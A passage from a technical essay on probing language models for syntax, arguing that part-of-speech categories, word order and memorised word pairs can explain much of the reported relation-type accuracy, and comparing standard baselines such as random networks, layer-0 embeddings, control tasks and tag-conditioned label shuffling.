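Newer evidence comes from left-to-right models. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech from Llama-3-8B's activations on a varied English treebank. Accuracy was 88% on layer-0 embeddings and 92% at layer 30. Most of what a linear classifier can learn about a word's category is therefore available before the model processes any context, so edge directions based on category could also exist at layer 0.

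A classifier could achieve some of this accuracy by memorising individual words. Bondielli and colleagues tested this on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the layer-30 activations as a small number of active features. Accuracy on these features was 88% with the real tags and 54% when the researchers gave each distinct word a random tag. Memorisation evidently contributes, but words in the same category also share something a classifier can use.

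Linear classification is weaker evidence for clusters than k-means is. If a flat boundary separates nouns from verbs, their means must differ in the direction across the boundary, and the mechanism depends on such a difference. But the classifier learns from tags which directions to use, while a cosine on raw edge vectors uses every direction at its original scale. High accuracy therefore doesn't show how large the difference between the means is relative to the noise.

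Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, investigated the noise more directly in two models that read in both directions and two left-to-right models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each word, they estimated how many independent directions the surrounding vectors vary in and how much the word's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. They trained a classifier on these measurements alone. It picked the correct part of speech out of seven 41% of the time for Gemma and 39% for Llama, compared with 18% and 16% when they shuffled each word's measurements.

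The result means that categories differ in the shape of their surroundings, and perhaps also in their location, so assuming equal noise for every category is too simple. In the left-to-right models, the middle-layer neighbours of determiners, pronouns and prepositions also overlapped least with their neighbours at the input. Vallisa and colleagues interpret this as words moving toward the ones they combine with grammatically. If a determiner moves toward its noun, the det edge becomes shorter and the determiner cluster looser, so clusters at layer 0 may not be as tight at layer 16.

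The answer depends on the distance between category means, relative to the spread within categories, at the layer where a study computes its no-probe score. Clustering accuracy and classification accuracy do not measure this ratio, but anyone with the activations and POS tags can calculate it directly.

### Clusters of edge vectors in multilingual BERT

If category means fully explained edge vectors, the vectors would form one cluster for each ordered pair of categories. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) provides a way to compare this prediction with actual edges. The researchers trained a Structural Probe on tree distances in 11 languages and calculated the mapped edge vector, head minus dependent, for every link. They plotted 100,000 of these vectors with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional vectors on a flat map and keeps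 neighbours together as far as possible. They used the relation labels only to colour the points, not to train the probe.

The clusters largely matched the labels of Universal Dependencies. In several places, though, edges with the same pair of categories fell into separate clusters:

- Subjects and objects formed different clusters, although both commonly join a verb to a noun.
- Adjectives that precede their noun, as in Chinese, were apart from those that follow it, as most do in French.
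- Determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives, and definite articles at the start of a sentence formed a further cluster of their own.

Category means can't produce any of these splits, so the mapped vectors must contain information beyond part of speech, but that information need not be syntactic. One would expect the determiner clusters if each word, or small group of similar words, had its own mean. Position can explain the sentence-initial articles, and word order can explain the two groups of adjectives.

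Word order could also separate subjects from objects. Suppose that subtracting an earlier word from a later one adds a small amount $\delta$ along an axis perpendicular to the category means, and that the opposite subtraction adds $-\delta$. English subjects usually precede the verb and objects follow it, so nsubj edges gain $\delta$ and obj edges gain $-\delta$. Without noise, their cosine falls from 1 to

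$$\frac{2 - \delta^2}{2 + \delta^2}$$

which is 0.78 for $\delta = 0.5$. Same-label pairs still have a cosine of 1, and the AUC in the example rises from 0.90 to a perfect 1.0, although the vectors contain only categories and word order. Chi and colleagues observed something consistent with this. Phrases such as "in the morning", which are neither subjects nor objects, tended to join the subject cluster when they came near the start of the sentence and the object cluster otherwise.

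A comparison in their appendix is closer to a no-probe baseline. Instead of using the trained map, they reduced the edge vectors to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation and uses no syntactic annotation. The major clusters remained, as did the finer division between nouns and pronouns, but the subject and object clusters overlapped. The part-of-speech account predicts this pattern for raw activations. The Structural Probe also brought out the distinction between subjects and objects, which goes beyond that pattern.

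The comparison is only suggestive. PCA may have discarded a small but consistent difference between subjects and objects that the full vectors contain. The researchers also judged the clusters by eye and acknowledged that t-SNE plots are hard to interpret, so they repeated one with several settings. Calculating AUC only on subject and object edges with noun dependents, before and after the map, would test the same point quantitatively.

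### The Structural Probe and the untrained network

The mean-plus-noise model may also explain why the Structural Probe could have a lower AUC than raw activations, and why a Polar Probe on an untrained network scored no better than chance. The explanations below are derived from the model, not from experiments.

The Structural Probe can reduce its training error by learning a map that shrinks the directions that separate categories and stretches those that distinguish one phrase from another. Directly linked words are one step apart in the tree and usually belong to different categories, whereas two determiners or two subjects are several steps apart. Category clusters instead place determiners close together and each one away from its noun. Shrinking and stretching the directions in this way corresponds to a larger $r$ in the formula for the typical cosine.

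The number of dimensions may matter too, since researchers often let the probe map into only about 100. Even if such a map preserved the ratio of category differences to noise exactly, the random variation in the cosines could increase from about 0.016 to 0.1. In the earlier table, that increase reduces the AUC from 0.90 to 0.79 when the noise is three times as long as the category mean.

The clearer separation of subjects and objects in the maps by Chi and colleagues is compatible with both ideas, because a probe can improve that distinction and still lower the overall AUC. In the 400-edge example, only a fifth of the different-label pairs combine a subject with an object, so a small loss on the other four-fifths can outweigh the gain.

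For the untrained network, the obvious explanation is that it has no part-of-speech categories. If every word starts with its own random vector, noun vectors are no more similar to each other than to verb vectors. The average over many different nouns and the average over many different verbs are both close to zero, and so is the difference between them.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a category with few members behaves differently. If all 200 determiners in the example are the word "the" and no noun or verb occurs twice, each det edge is a random noun vector minus the same vector for "the". Any two det edges then have a cosine of about 1/2, while every other pair has a cosine near zero. The AUC would be 0.83 pooled, or 0.67 averaged over labels, without any training on text.

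Chi and colleagues saw traces of such word-based grouping when they randomised the layers of multilingual BERT. Many clusters consisted of a single word, such as English "for" or French "pour". Their network kept its trained layer-0 embeddings, which may have made the words easier to tell apart. A fully random network would score 50% only if its layers made even frequent words hard to identify, or if the probe's training failed to detect which word was which. A no-probe score on the same random network, at layers 0 and 16, could distinguish these possibilities.

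## How much of a relation type do the two words already give away?

A researcher can use a treebank to calculate how well two words' parts of speech predict the label of the relation between them. This doesn't require running a language model, because the answer depends on English and on how linguists annotate it. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* list how often each label joins each pair of part-of-speech tags in the English Web Treebank, the corpus on which Diego-Simón and colleagues measured the no-probe AUC of 80%. Some pairs of tags nearly determine the label, while several labels remain possible for others, such as a verb and a noun.

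### Labels that repeat the part of speech

In "the three old cats", the first three words all modify the noun, but Universal Dependencies labels them differently because they belong to different categories: the determiner is *det*, the numeral is *nummod* and the adjective is *amod*. Universal Dependencies' *English Dependency Relations* arranges the whole inventory of relations by category, in a table with separate columns for nominal dependents, clauses, modifier words and auxiliaries.

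Clauses follow the same principle. A subject is labeled *nsubj* if it is a noun phrase and *csubj* if it is a clause, as in "What she said surprised him". The head's category can matter too. In Universal Dependencies, a clause that modifies a noun is an *acl*, and one that modifies a predicate is an *advcl*.

Some of the overlap between tags and labels therefore comes from the annotation scheme rather than the language model. Another scheme could label "the", "three" and "old" all as modifiers, and the same activations would then get a different AUC.

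Even for these labels, the overlap is not perfect. Practically every word labelled det has the determiner tag, but 4% of determiners have other labels in Universal Dependencies. The mismatch is larger for numerals. Nouns in the treebank have 2,088 numeral dependents but only 1,413 nummod dependents, so at least 32% of those numerals must have some other label.

### Two measures of the overlap

The simplest measure is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label for a pair of tags. If $a$ is the head's tag, $b$ the dependent's tag and $t$ a label, this accuracy is

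$$A(a,b) = \max_t P(t \mid a,b)$$

It ignores everything except the top label. A pair whose other links all share one label is easier to predict than a pair whose other links are scattered over ten, but both can have the same accuracy. Conditional entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

$$H(T \mid a,b) = -\sum_t P(t \mid a,b)\, \log_2 P(t \mid a,b)$$

Entropy is 0 bits if the two tags determine the label, 1 bit if two labels are equally likely, and 2 bits if four are. The average entropy over all tag pairs, weighted by how common each pair is, measures how much uncertainty about the label remains once the tags are known.

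| Head and dependent | Links | Commonest label | Accuracy of guessing it | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and determiner | 17,793 | det | 98% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Verb and auxiliary | 9,225 | aux | about 79% | 0.9–1.1 |
| Verb and pronoun | 15,362 | nsubj | 65% | 1.4–2.0 |
| Verb and noun | 20,397 | obj | 42% | 1.8–2.5 |
| Verb and verb | 10,861 | advcl or conj | at most 32% | at least 1.9 |

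These percentages and entropies are calculated from the published counts, which come from slightly different releases of the treebank. The entropies are ranges because exact counts are used only for the main labels of each pair. The lower figure treats all the rarer labels as one, and the higher figure assumes that the cases with rarer labels are spread evenly over every label they could have. The auxiliary row assumes that all words labelled *aux* have the auxiliary tag. For two verbs, the figures are limits derived from how often verbs carry each label and how often the dependents of verbs carry it. The label *conj* joins coordinated words, such as the verbs in "sat and waited".

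Many of the errors in the first two rows involve sub-labels. Universal Dependencies gives "all" in "all the cats" the label *det:predet*, and merging this with *det* raises accuracy from 98.4% to 99.6%. Merging *aux:pass*, the label for passive auxiliaries, with *aux* raises accuracy for verbs and auxiliaries from 79% to about 96%. The size of the overlap is therefore unclear if a study doesn't state whether it merged sub-labels.

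Noun–determiner, verb–pronoun and verb–noun pairs account for 53,552 links, more than a fifth of the treebank. Always guessing det, the most common label among these links, would be right 33% of the time. Guessing the most common label for each tag pair is right 67% of the time. If the rarer labels are grouped into one, knowing the tag pair reduces the entropy of the label by nearly half, from about 2.2 bits to 1.2. Including other tag pairs would change these figures, but the same calculation can be done for every link using the full treebank file.

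### Subjects and objects

Of the 20,397 links between a verb and a noun in Universal Dependencies, 8,488 are objects and 2,922 are subjects. Another common label is *obl*, which typically marks a prepositional phrase attached to the verb, such as "in the house" in "sleeps in the house". An older release of the treebank has 6,127 *obl* links between a verb and a noun.

If a test includes only subjects and objects, the tags are the same for every link, so they can't distinguish the two relations. A method that ignores the sentence and always guesses "object" is still right 74% of the time on this treebank, because objects outnumber subjects by almost three to one.

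The number of noun subjects is surprisingly low because many subjects are pronouns. The nsubj relation joins a verb and a pronoun 9,960 times, while obj does so only 2,694 times. English speakers tend to refer to the subject with a pronoun and introduce the object with a noun, as in "I read the article". The dependent's tag is therefore a useful clue to its role, even though nouns and pronouns can both fill either role.

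In the treebank, 24,064 nouns and pronouns are subjects or objects of verbs. Always guessing "subject" is right for 54% of them. A rule that labels every pronoun a subject and every noun an object is right for 77%. The corresponding figures for GUM, another English treebank, are 57% and 75%, calculated from Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for subjects and the corresponding counts for objects.

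Vectors that contain only part-of-speech categories can therefore separate subjects from objects somewhat better than chance on ordinary text. With perpendicular category means and no noise, verb–noun edges alone gave an AUC of 0.5 for subjects against objects. Adding pronouns in their treebank proportions raises it to 0.64, because two subject edges are more likely to share a category than a subject edge and an object edge are. To exclude this clue, a study has to hold the dependent's tag constant.

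### Cues within the words

The words themselves narrow the possible relation types further. Most English personal pronouns change form with their grammatical role. For example, "I", "he" and "they" are subject forms, while "me", "him" and "them" are not, so the two forms of each pronoun already have different embeddings at layer 0.

Universal Dependencies also annotates pronoun case, but a study can't simply use this annotation as a lexical cue. "You" and "it" have the same form in the nominative and accusative, and Universal Dependencies marks their case according to where they stand in the sentence, so a predictor given the annotation would receive part of the answer. These two words make up roughly three in ten of the treebank's 15,513 nominative or accusative pronouns. A safer control gives the predictor only the written form, which distinguishes "I" from "me" but leaves "you" ambiguous.

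Possessives are more clear-cut. The treebank has 3,705 genitive pronouns, such as "my" and "their", and Universal Dependencies lists 3,704 pronouns labeled *nmod:poss*, the relation for possessors. The near-identical totals suggest that the form almost determines the label. The pair of part-of-speech tags is less informative, because a noun can also be the head of a subject pronoun. In "She is a teacher", Universal Dependencies treats "teacher" as the head and "she" as its subject (*nsubj*). "My teacher" has the same pair of tags, but the words "my" and "she" distinguish the two relations.

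The specific auxiliary can also narrow down the relation type. "Has chased" and "was chased" both consist of an auxiliary and a verb, but "has" rules out aux:pass. "Was" can be either aux, as in "was chasing", or aux:pass, as in "was chased", and the form of the verb determines which. Neither case requires the rest of the sentence.

Animacy, whether a noun refers to a living being, is another likely cue for subjects and objects. Given only "reads", "boy" and "book", almost anyone would guess that the boy is the subject. A vector that encodes the meanings of the three words could support the same guess without encoding who did what in a particular sentence. To measure how strong this cue is in the English treebank, a researcher would have to label the nouns separately, because the annotation guidelines list animacy among the features that English does not use.

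### Cues from the rest of the sentence

Some strong cues lie outside the two words but don't require a full analysis of the sentence. According to Universal Dependencies' *Working Group on Core and Oblique Arguments and Adjuncts*, English subjects and objects are bare noun phrases, while obliques have a preposition, except for a few expressions of time such as "the whole week". A preposition before the noun therefore distinguishes most obliques from objects.

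Word order separates most subjects from objects. In the English Web Treebank, 96% of subjects (nsubj) come before their head and 96% of objects (obj) come after it. A rule that labels a dependent a subject if it comes before its head, and an object otherwise, is right for about 96% of each, compared with at most 77% using part-of-speech tags alone.

A delexicalised parser can use both cues. It is an ordinary dependency parser trained on sequences of POS tags instead of words, so it has no access to meaning, pronoun case or the identity of function words. For "The cat chases the mouse", its input is determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. From many annotated sentences with similar sequences, it can learn that the first noun is the verb's subject and the second is its object.

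The same parser would also parse "The mouse chases the cat" correctly, since it has the same tag sequence. Success on such a pair therefore shows that a method uses more information than fixed word vectors provide, but not that it uses more than the tag sequence.

Part-of-speech tags alone can't determine the parse when sentences have the same tag sequence but different structures. "The cat ate the mouse with relish" and "The cat ate the mouse with spots" have identical tags, but "relish" depends on "ate" and "spots" depends on "mouse". The relation labels also differ, because Universal Dependencies calls a prepositional phrase *obl* under a verb and *nmod* under a noun. Word meanings easily resolve the ambiguity, so a parser with access to the words could get both sentences right, while one with only tags must guess.

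A delexicalised parser has to find the links as well as label them, so its LAS is comparable to the LAS of a Polar Probe. The accuracies in the table above are comparable only to type scores, since the links come from the annotation. Both can serve as baselines, but the parser is the more demanding one because it also uses word order and neighbouring tags.

### Memorised word pairs in edge probing

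A probe with access to words could also memorise which label goes with a particular pair. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured how often this would work. In edge probing, a classifier receives the vectors of one or two stretches of text and predicts a label for them. The researchers examined 17 datasets for ten tasks, including labelling dependency relations in the English Web Treebank.

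Of the treebank's 25,049 test items, 38% occurred in the training data with only one label, so a lookup table could label them without any vectors. On the Penn Treebank, which has more than four times as much training data, the share was 62%.

A probe may not use a shortcut that exists in the data, so Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items and tested the same probes on the rest. They compared BERT and the related model RoBERTa with versions of each that had random weights. They represented each word pair as the average of the two words' top-layer vectors. The probe was either a linear classifier or a network with one hidden layer.

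With the hidden-layer probe, accuracy on the remaining relation labels was 81% for trained BERT and 42% for random BERT. The reported drops imply accuracies of about 86% and 58% on the full test set, so removing the memorisable items widened the gap from 28 points to 38. RoBERTa gave nearly the same results. The probes on random vectors had evidently depended more on memorised pairs, which inflated their accuracy on the full test set.

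The pattern was different when the task was to predict whether two words are linked. A lookup table could answer 42% of the test items in the English Web Treebank, but removing those items lowered the accuracy of trained and random BERT by similar amounts, to 79% and 73%. Memorised pairs therefore don't explain why the random model does so well. One possible explanation is BERT's position code, which is present even before training and could help a probe identify neighbouring words.

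For relation labels, Ray Choudhury and Kalra interpret the gap that remains after filtering as evidence that trained models encode grammatical knowledge better than random ones. The filter removes repeated items but leaves the part-of-speech shortcut in place. If "the mouse" occurs in the training data and "the walrus" doesn't, "the walrus" stays in the test set, and a probe can still label the relation by recognising a determiner and a noun. Trained BERT makes this easier because its vector for an unfamiliar noun resembles those of other nouns, so some of the 38 points could come just from encoding word categories better.

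## Which standard baselines detect the part-of-speech confound, and which miss it?

A baseline detects the part-of-speech confound if a probe that uses only the two words' parts of speech can't beat it. The baseline's vectors therefore need to contain as much information about parts of speech as the language model's vectors, but less about how the words in the sentence are linked. The random BERT that Ray Choudhury and Kalra used doesn't qualify, because a network that has never learned from text lacks both kinds of information. Researchers developed several of the standard baselines to catch probes that memorise the right label for each word instead.

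### Fully random networks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed how well such memorisation can work. They compared trained and untrained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, by training classifiers with a hidden layer of 1,000 units on the networks' vectors. The classifiers predicted either 45 ordinary POS tags or 1,327 supertags, which are finer categories that also describe how a word combines with others, such as whether a verb takes an object. As a crude comparison, they also gave each word the tag it had most often in the training data.

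| Task | Labelled data used | Commonest tag for each word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS tags | All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| POS tags | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | All | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the trained one on POS tags and 8 points on supertags. With 1% of the data, it fell below the crude method. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a classifier can identify nearby words from a random network's vector and then memorise which tags go with which combinations of words, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained classifiers to predict a neighbouring word from a vector, and vectors from untrained LSTMs gave better results than those from any trained LSTM.

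Their results for layer-0 embeddings show that random weights remove the similarity between words with the same part of speech. With all the labelled data, a classifier tagged 90.6% of words correctly from the trained model's embeddings and 90.2% from random ones. With 1% of the data, the figures were 89.7% and about 79%. Random embeddings still identify each word, but learning the tag of "cat" from them doesn't help a classifier tag "walrus". Trained embeddings place the two nouns close together, so the classifier can apply what it learned about one to the other.

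A fully random network therefore lacks everything that training provides, including the part-of-speech clusters. Vectors that contain only word categories, which had an AUC of 0.90 in the 400-edge example, would easily beat such a network.

### Why random networks look strong in some studies and weak in others

Diego-Simón and colleagues reported an AUC of 50% for a Polar Probe on a random language model, which seems at odds with the 93.7% POS tagging accuracy that Zhang and Bowman found for an untrained LSTM. One reason for the gap is that the two scores have different baselines. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, but a POS tagger that ignores the surrounding sentence already gets 89.9% of words right, less than 4 points below the untrained LSTM.

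UUAS also has a high baseline. Mysiak and Cyranka (2023), in *Is German secretly a Slavic language?*, trained Structural Probes on multilingual BERT and on a fully random network of the same design. On Polish, the UUAS was 83.2% for the trained model and 53.9% for the random one. The random network's score is only 5 points above the word chain's on English newspaper text, so it may reflect little more than which words are neighbours. A probe trained on French sentences with the random network still scored 50.1% on Polish. It can hardly have memorised Polish words, but it could have used position, which the network encodes the same way in both languages.

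The untrained LSTM was almost 14 points above the crude method on supertags, so different starting points don't explain everything. The type of probe probably also matters. Zhang and Bowman's classifiers had a large hidden layer, which can store many unrelated combinations of words. The Polar Probe has a single linear map, and memorising an edge's label raises the probe's AUC only if the map also makes that edge parallel to others with the same label.

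But linear maps can memorise a lot. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random tag, and a linear probe still learned to predict 71% of the tags. The Polar Probe's linear map could presumably have learned at least the word "the", so the 50% remains unexplained.

### Random layers on trained embeddings

Hewitt and Manning's random layer is a stricter control because it kept ELMo's trained layer-0 embeddings as input. The table compares their baselines with their probe's results. Mysiak and Cyranka report the figure for BERT, which is the highest Hewitt and Manning reached.

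| Input to the Structural Probe | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo's layer-0 embeddings | 26.8% |
| (No probe: each word linked to the next) | 48.9% |
| Random layer on ELMo's embeddings | 59.8% |
| ELMo's first contextual layer | 77.0% |
| BERT's best layer | 82.5% |

Hewitt and Liang used the same kind of random layer. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from that layer and 97.2% from ELMo's first trained layer, so parts of speech are almost equally available from both. The difference was much larger when the task was to pick each word's head. A bilinear probe, which uses one matrix to score every possible pair of words, found 79.9% of heads from the random layer and 89.7% from the trained one.

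Tagging accuracy differs by less than a point between the trained and random layers, so a probe that used only parts of speech would gain little from the trained layer. The ten-point gain in finding heads is therefore fairly good evidence that the trained layer contains more than parts of speech. It isn't conclusive, because a probe on the random layer may need to memorise more words to recover their parts of speech, which would leave it less capacity for finding heads. The result also concerns which words are linked, not the type of link. The Polar Probe study has no baseline of this kind, although one would be more informative about the type of link than a fully random model.

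### Layer-0 and static embeddings

Layer-0 embeddings, or older static vectors such as word2vec, are a simpler way to keep word categories while removing sentence context, because both assign each word a single vector. This baseline is easy to beat on relation existence. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, so their distance is zero for every $B$. The minimum spanning tree therefore always joins them, although determiners almost never link to each other. This helps explain why the embeddings scored 22 points below the word chain.

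For relation type, the same baseline is much harder to beat. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small classifiers to label the relation between a given head and dependent in the English Web Treebank. Accuracy was 72.7% with ELMo's word embeddings, which represent the two words without context, and 85.7% with its first contextual layer, so the rest of the sentence added 13 points.

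The 72.7% reflects whatever the classifier can learn from the words themselves, such as their usual parts of speech, their meanings and the forms of pronouns. A probe that used only each word's usual part of speech would do no better than this baseline.

But context also helps determine the part of speech of words such as "bear", which has the same layer-0 embedding whether it is a noun or a verb. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the trained language model's tagging accuracy rose from 90.6% on the embeddings to 96.9% on the upper layer. If errors on the two words of a link are independent, both tags are right for about 82% of links at layer 0 and 94% at the upper layer. A method that predicted labels only from these tags could therefore improve by up to 12 points between the two layers.

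The real improvement would be smaller, because many of the 45 tags mark distinctions that rarely affect the relation, such as singular versus plural nouns. Still, some of Kunz and Kuhlmann's 13 points could come from better tagging rather than sentence structure.

The matching baseline for a no-probe score is the AUC of the raw edge vectors at layer 0. If Llama-2's layer-0 AUC were also close to 80%, the words alone could account for nearly all of the result at layer 16. A much lower AUC would be harder to interpret, because the layer-0 vectors might contain the same categories with more noise.

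### Control tasks and selectivity

The random tags in Hewitt and Liang's experiment are an example of a control task. They drew a tag for each distinct word in proportion to how common the real tags are, so "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. For head prediction, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

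$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS tagging | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| POS tagging | Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| POS tagging | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Finding heads | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
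| Finding heads | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

These results are for ELMo's first contextual layer. The linear and hidden-layer probes tag words equally well, but the hidden-layer probe can also learn almost any set of random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the vectors. Selectivity can also differ between layers that give similar accuracy. A linear probe tagged 96.6% of words correctly on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the random layer, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the random layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer depend less on recognising individual words.

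The most selective probes in the table predict part of speech, so a probe that succeeds by detecting word categories can score high on selectivity. To apply the method to relation labels, a researcher could give each distinct pair of words a random label. On the three common tag pairs in the English Web Treebank, guessing from POS tags is right for 67% of the real labels. On the random labels, guessing from tags would do about as well as always guessing the most common label, which is right 33% of the time. Its selectivity would be about 34 points, slightly higher than any in the table, although it uses neither the words nor the sentence.

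Researchers still overinterpret selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". For relation type, selectivity can be high just because the representation encodes a different property that predicts the label.

Low selectivity can be misleading too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the language model for a label. It got 74.5% of random tags right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe, not the representation.

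A control task can detect the POS confound if the researcher builds it around parts of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control task built around a different confound, position. The researchers trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so a higher score on the real labels has to come from something else. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

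The equivalent for relations is to shuffle labels among edges whose heads have the same tag and whose dependents have the same tag. Labels such as nsubj and obj then swap at random among verb–noun edges, while almost all determiner–noun edges remain det. A method that uses only POS tags scores the same before and after. Conditional probing, which measures what a representation adds to a known input such as POS tags, has a similar aim, but shuffling also works without a probe because the researcher only has to recalculate the AUC.

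In the 400-edge example, vectors that encode only part-of-speech tags have an AUC of 0.90 with both the real and the shuffled labels. If the vectors also encode word order, which separates subjects from objects, the AUC is 1.0 with the real labels and about 0.93 with the shuffled ones. The drop shows that the vectors encode something beyond the two tags, but in this example it is only word order. Pronoun forms could cause the same drop.

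### Can any baseline establish that structure is present?

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that no existing baseline can detect the part-of-speech confound. They start from the finding that a word's vector contains a good deal of information about the words around it. They trained a classifier to predict a nearby word from a single BERT vector. At the best layer for each position, it was right 62% of the time for the next word, 51% for the previous one, 24% for words two places away and 15% for words three places away. At layer 0, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

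From this they formulate the *context-only hypothesis*: a probe may do its task using only the identities of neighbouring words. In their view, a study that claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and the usual baselines don't allow it to:

- Random word vectors and control tasks test only how much a probe can memorise.
- Layer-0 embeddings contain no neighbouring words, so a probe could beat them just by using the neighbours.
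- Random layers do mix in neighbouring words, but a trained layer may preserve the same words in a more useful form or include different ones.

A decisive baseline would be the trained vectors with only the structure removed. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that anyone can build one without first fully understanding the model.

The argument also applies to the part-of-speech confound. If a word and its neighbours can be identified from a vector, so can most of their parts of speech, and a delexicalised parser can recover part of the tree from parts of speech alone.

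Another common safeguard is to make the probe so simple, or give it so few examples, that it can't learn the task by itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this on relation labels and found that with 1,024 examples or fewer, classifiers did better on layer 0 than on layer 6. This is the opposite of what should happen if BERT's middle layers represent the labels in an accessible form, because their advantage over layer 0 would then grow as the training data shrinks.

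A brief look at the errors suggested that this was because the layer-0 classifiers were quicker to learn the simplest relations, such as det, which they could probably identify easily from words like "the". Limiting the training data may therefore make the POS confound worse, since a probe first learns the labels that the two words nearly determine.

These comparisons are also sensitive to non-linguistic details such as vector size. ELMo's word embeddings have half as many dimensions as its contextual layers. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the doubled embeddings overtook the first contextual layer with up to about 2,000 training examples.

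Earlier experiments by Zhang and Bowman provide the best empirical evidence that the classifiers don't rely only on the identities of neighbouring words. Classifiers identified neighbouring words more accurately from untrained LSTMs than from trained ones, but they tagged parts of speech more accurately from the best trained models, especially when labels were scarce. If they had used only the identities of neighbours, they should have tagged more accurately from the untrained LSTMs.

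This reply rules out the simplest version of the context-only hypothesis, but trained vectors might still discard the exact neighbour and keep its category. A vector for "cat" might encode that a determiner comes before it, but not whether that determiner is "the" or "a". A probe could then predict tags and relations from categories and word order, which is close to what a delexicalised parser does.

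Another objection is that the hypothesis sets an impossible standard. A parser has only the words and their order to work with, so any tree it finds is in some sense recoverable from context. If "context" includes every word in the sentence, no result could show that a vector contains structure in addition to context. Kunz and Kuhlmann partly accept this, concluding that restricted probes can show only how easy a task is to learn from the features in a representation.

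A baseline can be useful if it rules out one specific alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. Part of speech is a good one to test because treebanks supply the tags. Another approach is to change the test sentences, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) does with nonsense "Jabberwocky" sentences.

### Baselines in the published literature

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of these, 147 used probing, and 85% of those reported recovering syntactic information. The success rate was similar across kinds of phenomena, including parts of speech and hierarchical structure (such as tree depth and nested clauses).

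Graichen and colleagues fitted a regression to more than 1,500 accuracy scores from outside the standard benchmarks, controlling for model type and the resources available for each language. Scores for parts of speech and other properties of words were about 12 points above average, while scores for hierarchical structure were about 6 points below. They see the mismatch as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably show how well a model represents syntax or whether the model uses it.

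The POS confound could contribute to this pattern, because a probe can do fairly well on a structural task by using word categories. The pattern also has simpler possible explanations. The review sorts probing studies into only three outcomes (successful, mixed and unsuccessful) and relies on the studies' own descriptions of their results, so it can't show moderate differences in accuracy. Studies that find nothing may also be less likely to be published, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge.

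The review doesn't show how many of the positive results would remain positive against a stricter baseline. It records each probing study's outcome and the layer where the probe worked best, but not the baselines the study reported. A study that only beat a random network can therefore count as a success, just like one that controlled for parts of speech. The database is public and open to additions, so other researchers could add the baselines.

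The table below applies to relation type. A "POS-only probe" uses only the parts of speech of the two linked words.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes | Could a POS-only probe beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a fully random network | The probe, the labels and some information about which words occur | Part-of-speech clusters and everything else learned from text | Yes, easily |
| Probe on random layers above trained embeddings | The probe, most information about categories and some about neighbouring words | What the trained layers learned about using context | Probably only by a little |
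| Probe on layer-0 or static embeddings | The probe, the words and their usual categories | The rest of the sentence | Only where context determines a word's category |
| Raw layer-0 edge vectors, no probe | The trained embeddings and the scoring method | The rest of the sentence | Yes, if categories form tighter clusters at the higher layer or depend on context |
| Control task with random labels for words or word pairs | The probe and the trained vectors | Any linguistic content in the labels | Yes |
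| Labels shuffled among edges with the same pair of tags | The trained vectors and how often each label occurs with each tag pair | Any other connection between edges and labels | No |

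## How can a study measure what a probe finds beyond part of speech?

A researcher can train a classifier to predict the relation label from only the two words' part-of-speech tags, then measure how far the probe's score exceeds the classifier's. Both are trained and tested on the same links. The tags-only classifier's score is the floor, the best result obtainable from a declared set of simple inputs.

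### The tags-only floor

For each pair of tags, the simplest such classifier predicts the label that pair has most often in the training sentences.

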